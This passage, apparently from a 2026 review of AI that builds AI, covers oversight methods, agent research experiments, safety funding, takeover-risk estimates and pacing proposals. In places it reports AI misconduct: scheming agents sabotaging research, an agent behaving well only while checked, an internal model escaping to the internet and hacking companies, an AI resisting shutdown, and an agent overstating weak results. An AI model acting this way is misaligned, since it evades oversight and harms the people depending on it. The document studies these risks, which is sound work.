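| More need for labor than for compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| More routine work than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Commercial incentive | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Little danger of sabotage by scheming agents | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Weighted average | | 5.2 | 6.5 |

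Capabilities research scores higher than safety research, mainly because its feedback is clearer. Safety research needs less compute, which helps it almost as much, since a company can add agents faster than chips. Doubling the weight on compute would narrow the gap but not close it. Work on better algorithms for the first stage of training, a capabilities area that needs large experiments, scores below three of the five safety areas. Alignment theory scores lowest of all, at 4.0.

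The numbers are informed guesses that combine ratings from three language models with those of one person, made after about a week's work. A commenter also argued that the forecast is wrong about the length of tasks. Once agents can reliably do a week's work, the commenter said, testing whether a new agent is better may take weeks, while many safety experiments will still take minutes or hours. Chen and colleagues worry instead that alignment experiments will become slow. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took half an hour, but more serious failures may appear only when a model works for days. Alignment would then keep improving, but more slowly than capabilities.

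### Training agents without a reliable judge

In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, Leike said one reason for optimism is that judging an answer is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research. Hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks are the exceptions. Training agents on these tasks with human ratings would teach the agents people's mistakes, so companies need another training method.

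One option is to train agents on a related task that people can check and hope the skill carries over. To teach an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest, a company could have it predict the results of existing honesty tests, because those predictions have right answers. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent may only get better at predicting the results of bad tests.

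Carlsmith suggests studying how skills carry over from easier problems to harder ones that people can still check. If training on the easiest physics problems makes an agent reliable on harder ones, that is some evidence that it will be reliable on problems too hard for anyone to check. This is still an extrapolation, and it would fail if the agent behaved well only while people could check its answers.

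The other option is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue for opposite answers until they reach a single disputed step that a person can check. This suits a mathematical proof, in which one wrong step is decisive. But experts may disagree about some steps in a safety assessment, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about a real one. The assessment also has to combine probabilities that depend on each other, which Bowkis and colleagues say existing methods don't do well. Breaking up the problem still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

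Researchers can test these methods before relying on them. Carlsmith proposes giving physicists who don't know string theory an AI system that has never seen certain recent results in the field, then checking whether they can use it to reproduce those results. Bowkis and colleagues propose similar tests, in which non-experts judge work that experts can grade. They also suggest having one group of agents hide errors in a collection of papers while another group helps people find them.

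If such tests went well, people might need less automation than they expected. A commenter on *Automation collapse*, an earlier forum post, points out that a good argument for trusting an automated method might also work for a simpler one, in which people define more of the structure. But the commenter also says that nobody yet has a well-developed argument that people can recognize correct automated safety work.

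### What the experiments of 2026 tested

Anthropic's two experiments mostly tested research that aims to improve a measurable score. They show that agents can make real progress when people supply a good measure. Claude Sonnet 5's work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 also provides one example of a weaker model working on a slightly stronger one. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to work that is hard to supervise.

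Kirgis and colleagues gave agents more open-ended questions, the central ones from two unpublished AI papers. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question. The original authors graded the agent's papers as if reviewing them for a conference, and clearly rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had done all the engineering without help, but it tested its ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. It also gave up on its most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the budget unspent. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways.

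This supports the view that agents do worse without a clear measure of success. It gives less support to the claim that people won't notice. The experts saw the problems, and AI reviewers raised many of the same objections while the agent was still working. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats. Researchers who get work like this know they don't have an answer, which is much safer than wrongly believing they do. But the experts had spent months on the same questions and knew that an AI system had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions and planned to repeat the test with newer models.

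The studies of planted errors and shared mistakes support two other parts of the argument, though these studies come from psychology, law and forecasting. No experiment has tested whether a company would become overconfident after combining a large body of alignment research by AI agents into one safety assessment. Experiments also haven't tested whether methods that work on today's models still work on systems whose actions people can't understand.

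Chen and colleagues suggest an experiment on a related gap, the failures that no benchmark yet covers. Researchers could train a system on records of earlier models to predict which new kinds of misbehavior will appear in the next generation, and then compare its predictions with what happened. Companies already have several generations of models to try this on.

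## How safety researchers should divide their effort

A safety researcher with a free year could test whether records of earlier models help predict how the next one will misbehave. They could instead study AI in power grids. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. Both projects are worth doing, but knowing which danger is larger is not enough to decide which project should get the next researcher or the next million dollars.

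### Size, neglect and tractability

People who give advice on careers and donations often compare problems by three criteria: how much harm a problem could do, how few people already work on it, and how much progress extra work would bring. Multiplied together, they give the benefit of one more researcher:

benefit = (harm avoided per 1% of the problem solved) × (% solved per 1% more researchers) × (% that one person adds to the number of researchers)

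These factors stand for size, tractability and neglect. One person adds 1 percent to a field of 100 people but only 0.2 percent to a field of 500.

An additional researcher can achieve more by working on a smaller danger if fewer people already work on it. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI that builds AI could cause 100 units of harm and has 500 people working on that danger, while AI used in the world could cause 40 units and has 100 people working on it. Suppose also that doubling the number of people on either danger removes a tenth of the harm. Adding 500 people to the larger danger would remove 10 units, or 0.02 per person. Adding 100 people to the smaller one would remove 4 units, or 0.04 per person, so the next researcher would achieve twice as much there.

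In this example, most researchers should still work on the larger danger. The best split of the same 600 people is proportional to the harm, with about 430 on AI that builds AI and 170 on AI used in the world. If the example's original staff numbers were reversed, the next researcher would achieve 12.5 times as much on the larger danger. So the answer depends heavily on how many people already do each kind of work.

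### What 25 AI researchers said

Lermen cites interviews in which 20 of 25 researchers ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. These interviews are the most direct evidence of how large the field thinks the danger is. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate AI research, what companies would do with systems that could do this, and the risks and possible remedies.

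Eighteen of the 25 people interviewed said that automating AI research would make other dangers worse, and 17 worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Only six raised the concentration of power. Sixteen also expressed doubt at some point that AI progress would feed on itself explosively.

*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), a later account of the interviews, says that 12 of the 21 people who clearly addressed the question expected current trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Interviewees explained this split by saying that company researchers see fast progress firsthand, that people who believe in the technology tend to leave universities for companies, and that companies have an incentive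 to exaggerate because they answer to investors.

The sample probably leans toward people who already took the idea seriously. Only 14 percent of those invited took part. Field and colleagues found seven participants through the literature on self-improving AI and related subjects and ten through recommendations and professional contacts, though they deliberately looked for dissenters. The interviews took place about a year before METR's assessment of Anthropic, so some participants may have changed their minds since.

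The most common worry, that automating AI research makes other dangers worse, doesn't automatically favor studying AI R&D. Suppose that faster AI research would raise the risk of an engineered pandemic from 1 to 3 percent. Preventing the speed-up would bring the risk back to 1 percent, but so would vaccines and screening that cut the higher risk by two-thirds. The case for studying AI R&D is stronger if the speed-up makes many dangers worse, because vaccines and screening help with only one of them.

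### Takeover or slow adjustment

Paul Christiano is more alarmed than most of his colleagues. He heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He means that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could not stop them.

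A week later, in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk of a takeover within a year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if companies don't slow down. He thought people would quite likely lose control at some point during a rapid intelligence explosion, and that no current approach had better than even odds of preventing that.

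These judgements come from one expert, Christiano, who gave them as a private citizen. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he based them partly on METR's findings and on hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. Christiano also wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, though he admits that this view is not widely held.

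In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but to transform society only as fast as people and organizations can change. Two of them had compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The 2026 paper treats alignment as one defense among many and calls resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected. It also expects highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, making one company's models safe won't protect people from everyone else's.

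The main disagreement is over whether slow institutions can contain very powerful AI. A hospital that takes years to adopt a new tool delays the tool's benefits and harms, but that delay would not stop an AI system that had escaped human control.

But resilience would help even in Christiano's scenario. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) describes Christiano's worry that such a system could recruit human allies and confuse the public about who was to blame when a government tried to shut it down. A takeover would be harder if governments could quickly work out what was happening and if infrastructure could run without AI.

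Kapoor and colleagues take recursive self-improvement seriously and have made measuring it part of their research program. They want early warning of it, and they suspect that existing tests mislead because success on most of them is easy to verify. Someone who shares their outlook therefore also has a reason to study AI that builds AI, but less reason to abandon other research for it.

### Where the money and people go

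Funding for AI safety is growing fast. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, which gave about $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Many of the figures are estimates, and the totals count some money twice because funders give to each other.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Focus within AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Technical research, security, policy and training people |
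| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Biological and cyber resilience, model safety, effects on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Advice to large donors, plus its own AI fund |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100M | Safety and governance in Asia and Europe |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Mostly threats to humanity's survival |
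| Seven smaller funders | $32M | $138M | Mixed |

More than half of the money expected in 2026 comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) counts only technical safety, security and field-building. That total rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and should pass $1 billion in 2026. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* reports that the technical team accounted for more than $150 million of the 2025 grants.

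These figures don't separate AI R&D from other uses of AI, but several of the largest grants are relevant to AI R&D. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, whose data inform much of the debate about an intelligence explosion. Redwood Research will get more than $70 million over two years.

The number of people working on AI safety has grown more slowly than Coefficient Giving's funding commitments, which grew about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025 and 500 on non-technical work such as policy, up from 400 in total in 2022. That is growth of about 40 percent per year, a rate at which the field doubles in two years. The count probably misses many university researchers, because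 it is based on the staff of AI safety organizations.

Very few of these people seem to specialize in AI that builds AI. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) gives rough staff estimates for each research agenda. It estimates that 1 to 10 full-time researchers work on supervising AI systems that improve other AI systems, and 2 to 20 on training strong models with weaker ones. By comparison, it estimates that 100 to 200 work on understanding how neural networks function, and more than 100 on safeguards such as filters for harmful requests. These estimates predate Anthropic's experiments of 2026. They could also be far off, because the reviewers were not specialists and spent only about two hours on each entry, but counting errors alone are unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

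Counting only AI safety staff also makes safety work on AI used outside AI R&D look more neglected than it is. Drug regulators, bank auditors and aviation investigators already deal with dangerous failures in their industries, and some of their work covers AI. It doesn't cover everything, as hospitals' use of a poor sepsis model showed. If Pendleton and colleagues are right, critical infrastructure has a similar gap, so some uses of AI outside AI R&D may be as neglected as AI R&D itself.

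### What outsiders can achieve

AI R&D may also get little attention from outsiders because they can't do much about it. Even METR couldn't publish most of its best evidence from Anthropic, and few researchers get as much access. Field points out that company researchers see new capabilities months before the public does. The gap could widen if companies keep models that can do AI research for internal use, as half of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question expected. Only four expected public release.

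This is a serious objection to some projects, such as measuring how much of a company's research AI does. It matters much less for research on how faults pass between models or how well people catch agents' mistakes. Nief and colleagues tested subliminal learning without access to any company's internal systems, and Kirgis and colleagues used commercial agents to test open-ended research. Outsiders can also design the measurements that companies would need to report. But a researcher whose project depends on internal data should probably get a job at a company, or an agreement with one, before committing to the project.

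One advantage of research on AI used in the world is that its results are easier to measure. Researchers can often find out within a few years whether a remedy works, but nobody can yet measure how many catastrophes better oversight of AI R&D has prevented.

In the formula above, easier measurement raises tractability. If research on AI R&D solved only half as much of its problem per researcher, the best number of people to assign to it would fall from about 430 of the 600 to about 330, which is still a majority. Measurable harms also tend to attract other people who can reduce them, such as insurers, regulators and the companies whose customers complain, but hardly anyone outside the AI companies has a commercial reason to look for hidden faults in the training of the next model.

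### Lasting fixes and a short window

Later systems can inherit remedies as well as faults. A better procedure for one hospital's AI helps that hospital's patients, while a better way to train honest models could help everyone who uses later models, in hospitals and elsewhere. Research on AI R&D therefore has unusually wide reach, provided that the improvement lasts. Anthropic didn't test whether it lasted when Claude Sonnet 5 helped to align an early version of Opus 4.8.

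Research on public uses can have a similar reach if companies learn from it, as OpenAI did from the goblins. A researcher who finds a new failure in a medical chatbot may improve later models if the developer traces the failure to its cause.

If Christiano is right about the timing, research on AI R&D is also much more urgent, because methods for supervising automated researchers are of little use once people have lost control of those researchers. But urgency matters most for people who can contribute immediately. Someone who needs a year of training would miss a one-year window, and in a two-year window would get half as much done as an experienced colleague. Even by Christiano's estimate, there is about a two in three chance that superintelligence won't arrive within a year, so newcomers can reasonably prepare for longer timelines.

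Coefficient Giving hedges in this way. One of its teams plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while others spread their work across shorter and longer timelines. It also thinks most of its work is worth doing even if such AI takes much longer to arrive.

### Research that serves both uses

Much of the field doesn't have to choose between studying AI used for AI R&D and AI used for other work, because the same models do both. Moving researchers who study how neural networks function into a separate program on AI R&D could replace useful general research with a narrower version of it.

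Researchers can often keep their topic and change what they test. A team that studies honesty could check whether agents accurately report failed training experiments, in addition to asking chatbots factual questions. A team that tests human oversight could plant errors in code that trains a model. These changes might take a few weeks, and the methods would still apply to medicine or finance. Researchers would also learn whether a method that works in conversation works on an agent that spends days changing a training system.

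Some research on AI R&D could also speed it up, though the risk varies a lot between projects. Measuring how many mistakes reviewers miss does little to make agents better at capabilities research. A public benchmark of research skill might do more, because developers can train their models to score well on it. Researchers can reduce this risk by keeping the test questions private and publishing only the scores, but that makes the results harder for others to check.

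### The next researcher and the next million dollars

Skilled people are scarcer than money in AI safety. Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is staff time. Its *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of new safety organizations, describes top talent as the bottleneck. The forum post *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that filling a gap takes far more staff time per dollar than other grants do when nobody has sent a good application for it. A capable researcher's choice of subject may therefore matter more than where another million dollars goes.

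Money helps most when it buys something existing researchers lack. A million dollars would pay for more than 300 attempts by agents at open-ended AI research, at the $3,000 per question that Kirgis and colleagues allowed. But each attempt also needs an unpublished research question and an expert who has spent months on that question and can grade the result. A funder would run out of willing experts long before it ran out of money, so it might do better to pay for experts' time and run fewer tests.

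A large funder can support both kinds of work, adding to each until the next grant looks equally good in either, but a researcher usually has to pick one. For someone who could do both equally well, AI that builds AI looks like the better choice in late 2026, because few people specialize in it and its failures could affect every later system. Personal fit can easily outweigh these reasons. An engineer who has spent ten years protecting power grids would probably achieve more by making them safe from AI failures than by starting again in machine learning.

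The advantage should also shrink as more people enter the field. Suppose 50 people now work mainly on AI that builds AI. If the benefit of adding a researcher is inversely proportional to the number already there, as in the earlier example, the 500th would add only about a tenth as much as the 50th. Long before then, the next researcher might do more good in a hospital or a power company.

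## Proposals to limit or redirect AI R&D automation

Safety researchers can choose what to study, but AI companies decide how much of their compute goes into building the next AI system, and governments can overrule the companies. In 2026, employees, executives, think tanks and members of Congress proposed ways to change those decisions. Many discuss "pacing", which means limiting the speed of AI R&D automation once it passes stated thresholds, for instance by moving resources to other uses.

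### The employees' letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Jack Clark. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the ability to slow down if it became necessary, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Some people in the companies want more, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared an intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and called for a coordinated slowdown (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

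The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, examined the letter in August. It identified three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI R&D, that this would be dangerous, and that the option to pace is a good response. The letter doesn't justify any of them in detail. IFP thinks the first has some empirical support, and cites a simple METR forecast that AI will do more than 99 percent of AI R&D tasks by 2032. The other two rest on qualitative arguments that IFP couldn't rule out. At the time, Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent speed-up in AI progress, but METR later estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, which makes the letter's case stronger than it looked in August.

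### Moving compute to other uses

In IFP's version of pacing, experts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Companies that crossed a threshold would get incentives to move compute and staff from that research to one of two other uses. They could spread the benefits of existing AI by running models for customers and building new applications, such as successors to AlphaFold. Or they could work on making further automation safer, by improving the models themselves or helping society withstand them.

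This proposal would make the choice between AI that builds AI and AI for external goods a matter of policy, but only above the threshold. Below it, companies could automate AI R&D as much as they liked. Even above it, IFP expects that AI could improve much faster than it does today.

How much compute would have to move? Suppose that AI research at a company runs at ten times today's pace, and that the threshold is three times. If λ again measures how much a larger research workforce speeds up progress, the company may keep this share of the compute it uses for capabilities research:

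share kept = (3/10)^(1/λ)

The company keeps 30 percent with λ at 1 but only 9 percent with λ at 0.5, because the researchers it loses were mostly duplicating each other's work.

One cut wouldn't be enough either, because as software improves, the remaining chips can run more AI researchers and progress speeds up again. In the simple growth model with λ at 1 and r at 1.9, the company would have to cut its research compute by another 28 percent each time its software doubled in efficiency to hold the pace steady. At three times today's pace, software doubles in efficiency about every six weeks, so after a year the company could use only about 7 percent of the compute it kept after the first cut. With r at 1.2 it could use about 40 percent, and with r below 1 progress would slow without further cuts. These figures assume a fixed stock of chips, and the thresholds are invented, but they suggest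 that a rule fixing an amount of compute would soon be out of date. A rule limiting the pace of progress would last longer, provided that pace could be measured well enough.

IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to work out thresholds with companies and outside experts, and proposes none itself. Together they would also plan how to move staff and compute without ruining the companies. IFP leaves open whether the government should influence where the freed resources go. Redirecting chips to medicine, for example, would also require money for trials and data.

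IFP doesn't think today's automation justifies using such a plan. Most of its 23 recommendations are preparations that would be useful even if the danger never came, such as stronger defenses against cyberattacks and pandemics, and at least $84 million a year for CAISI. IFP fears that without preparation, a frightened public would demand something cruder. A ban on new data centers, for example, would slow AI research but also take compute away from everyone else.

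### Anthropic's offer and its waiting period

In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so too and everyone could verify it. An agreement would have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. The company said it could pause alone at any time, but that this would mostly change which company led.

By the end of November, Anthropic had started to limit itself anyway. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wants to slow down at what he considers the most dangerous stage. He asks Congress for a law on frontier AI with five elements, which Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarizes:

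- Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed testers examine models and can block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like that of employees, much as bank supervisors do.
- Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
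- Companies may not train or deploy models above certain levels of ability without matching gains in safety and security.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research that makes future models more capable, though safety and security teams may use it. Amodei said the delay could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

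A wait of this kind costs less time than it seems to, because researchers keep working with the previous model. If research with the new model is g times as fast, then

progress lost per model = length of wait × (1 − 1/g)

Suppose a new model arrives every 120 days and makes research 1.5 times as fast as the old one. A 14-day wait would then lose about 5 days of progress per model, or 4 percent. The proposed legal wait would lose 20 to 30 days, or 17 to 25 percent. The wait would matter much more if automation shortened the cycle. If new models came every month, a 60-day wait would prevent any model from helping to build its direct successor. In Ord's terms, the wait sets a minimum generation time, which prevents runaway growth in his model. But a company might avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps, none of which counts as significant.

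Anthropic also postponed the first training stage of its next model from November to January at the earliest, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment and security work. It has stopped general releases of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. Amodei calls all these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. The steps affect AI for external goods differently. A new model can still be used for medicine during the 14-day wait, but holding back releases keeps it from outside scientists, while the company can still use it for AI R&D after the wait.

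### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Many developers already name automated AI R&D as a danger in their safety policies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, according to Clymer and colleagues. Google DeepMind's 2025 policy, for example, covers the risk that someone might misuse models that can speed up AI progress to obtain or spread other dangerous models. Anthropic sets its threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

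These policies already exist and need no new law. But the company sets the threshold, measures whether it has been reached, and can change the policy. Live in the Future's *Anthropic Proposed a Global AI Pause 101 Days After Removing Its Own* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic deleted a binding commitment to halt development if safety fell behind capability.

The companies also lack a common standard. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, says there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring. It has started a project to find some, with an initial grant of $875,000. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first article in a series, asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which arrangements of people and AI systems call for stronger safeguards.

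### What the law covers

Laws on AI mostly deal with products, so they can fail to cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. The European Union's AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act go further by requiring frontier developers to have safety frameworks that also cover internal deployment. But IFP points out that neither law requires disclosures specific to automated R&D. Neither would have required OpenAI to disclose that one of its internal models had reached the open internet and hacked other companies.

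IFP describes three federal bills that would fill part of this gap. The FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, would have developers send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, from May 2025, would protect employees who report dangers. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June 2026, would require a report when an internal model shows that it can materially speed up AI research "when unprompted". Read literally, that wording could exclude the usual case, in which staff tell agents to do the research.

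The most restrictive proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, a November article in the magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, a priority for the next Congress. That ban would leave current practice legal if it defined recursive self-improvement as full automation, but would prohibit work that every leading AI company does daily if the definition covered any AI system that helps to improve AI.

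The Sanders-Casar bill has not become law. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) wrote on November 30 that American AI legislation had largely stalled. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, which improves the chances that some bill will pass, though President Trump could veto it. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that the current Congress doesn't pass.

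The main national measure for now is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed on September 29. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Reuters reported on December 3, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The auditors could reveal how companies use their internal models, but these measures don't limit AI R&D by themselves.

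| Proposal | What would change | Trigger | Who checks | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFP's pacing plan | Compute and staff move to applications, safety or resilience | Risk thresholds that nobody has set yet | CAISI, with better verification tools | Experts can set good thresholds in advance |
| Anthropic's June offer | Frontier development slows or pauses | Other leading developers verifiably do the same | A system that doesn't exist yet | Rivals in several countries will agree |
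| Amodei's waiting period | New models can't improve the next ones for 60 to 90 days | A significantly more capable model | Most likely the evaluators and testers in the same plan | People can separate capabilities research from other work |
| White House accord | Companies get safety teams and outside auditors | Fixed dates | Auditors that the companies hire | Companies will keep voluntary promises |
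| Sanders-Casar bill | Superintelligent AI and its precursors become illegal | Listed traits of a system | The federal government | The traits identify dangerous systems and few others |

### Telling AI research from other software work

Limiting AI R&D requires recognizing it, which Anthropic has tried to do with its customers' requests. The technical report on Claude Fable 5, which Willison quotes, describes safeguards that make the model less effective at helping to develop frontier language models, for example by designing AI chips or building the systems that run large training jobs. Anthropic doesn't tell customers when this happens. It estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations.

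That is about 300 requests per million, so a filter would have to be very accurate. If it wrongly flagged one ordinary request in a thousand, it would flag about 1,000 ordinary requests per million. Willison also objects to a model that secretly gives worse answers. A customer whose chip design fails can't tell whether the idea was bad or the model deliberately gave a worse answer.

Inside an AI company, the difficulty is different because nearly all the technical work relates to AI. Anthropic's waiting period depends on separating capabilities research from safety and security work, but an agent that fixes a memory error in shared training code helps both. A team could also call its project alignment research when the main result will be a more useful model, as happened with training on human ratings.

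A threshold based on how fast a company's models improve avoids some of this sorting, because it doesn't depend on how the company labels its experiments. But METR could only place Anthropic's speed-up at roughly 1.3 to 3. If the threshold were 2, a company and its regulator could argue for months about whether the company had crossed it, while the models kept improving. A band would be more practical. For instance, closer monitoring could begin at an estimate of 1.5, and the company would then have to show that it was still below 2.

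### Checking compliance

IFP thinks governments could enforce limits within one country without new technology, since they can take companies to court. Enforcing limits between countries would currently require large-scale inspections or shutting down data centers. Anthropic thinks verification is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment, and because whoever continues in secret may gain a large lead.

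IFP describes several tools that could make inspections less intrusive. Meters in a data center could record power use, from which inspectors could infer what kind of work the chips are doing. Secure features on the chips could confirm certain facts about their use without revealing the data. A trusted AI system could examine a company's secret files, report only whether it had broken the agreement, and then have its memory erased. None of these tools is ready, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on them.

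An inspector could also rerun a random sample of a data center's jobs and compare the results with what the operator declared. If a share f of the jobs breaks the rules and the inspector checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 percent of jobs are violations, 300 spot checks will find at least one about 95 percent of the time. This assumes that a violation is always detectable when checked, but a job can match its description and still serve a forbidden purpose, such as testing a training method under the name of a safety study. Spot checks also miss undeclared data centers, so IFP wants intelligence agencies to search for large stocks of chips abroad, much as they track nuclear material.

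IFP proposes a contest to find weaknesses early. Teams would get small computing clusters, sign mock agreements about how to use them, and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that someone else cheated. This seems worth funding even for people who doubt that pacing will ever be necessary, since the same tools could verify other agreements, such as a promise not to train models on dangerous virus research.

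### Rivals who don't join

In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed the idea of a slowdown, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported. American companies also fear that if they pause, their American competitors won't.

The problem resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory. Suppose an outcome is worth 3 to a company if everyone slows down, 4 if it alone races ahead, 1 if everyone races and 0 if it slows down alone. Whatever the others do, racing pays better, so everyone races and gets 1 instead of 3. Now suppose there is an agreement, and others detect cheating with probability d and go back to racing. Cheating is then worth

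4 × (1 − d) + 1 × d = 4 − 3d

This is less than 3 if d is above one third, so even mediocre verification would be enough. But if racing ahead in secret were worth 20, d would have to be above 89 percent. Verification therefore has to be better when people expect more power from automated AI research.

The incentives change if racing is dangerous to whoever does it. A company that values racing alone at less than 3, because it might lose control of its own systems, would prefer to slow down if it trusted the others to slow down too. Anthropic's June offer fits that description. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) analyzes how to decide whether to start recursive self-improvement when another party faces the same decision, but argues that people lack a clear framework for thinking about the likely outcomes. Rivals may therefore disagree about which game they are playing.

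A country that leads in AI can slow down on its own for a while and stay ahead. IFP estimates that the United States is about eight months ahead of China in AI capabilities. If American companies went at half of China's pace, that lead would shrink by half a month each month and last 16 months. If they had automated their research and slowed from ten times today's pace to three times, their lead over Chinese companies working at today's pace would still grow. But if Chinese companies also reached ten times today's pace, they would close the gap in about five weeks. A unilateral limit is therefore much easier to sustain before rivals automate their own research.

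IFP wants to lengthen the lead to more than two years through tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment and better protection against model theft. It argues that this would give the United States more time and a stronger negotiating position. The approach could also make China less willing to cooperate. Still, the two governments have begun to talk about AI risks, and Amodei's essay mentions White House steps toward a hotline for reporting incidents.

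### The case against restriction

The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech, disputes the claim that self-improving software would lead to an all-powerful AI system. If the group is right, a slowdown would delay useful technology to prevent an outcome that would not occur anyway. Axios reports that about 40 percent of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a sudden halt could also hurt many people who have never used it.

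The harm to medicine would depend on the type of limit. For a disease whose trials take years, a 60-to-90-day wait before a new model may be used to develop its successor would hardly change when patients get a drug, especially if biologists could use the model in the meantime. A ban on advanced AI development would do far more harm, because it would also stop improvements in the general models that scientists use.

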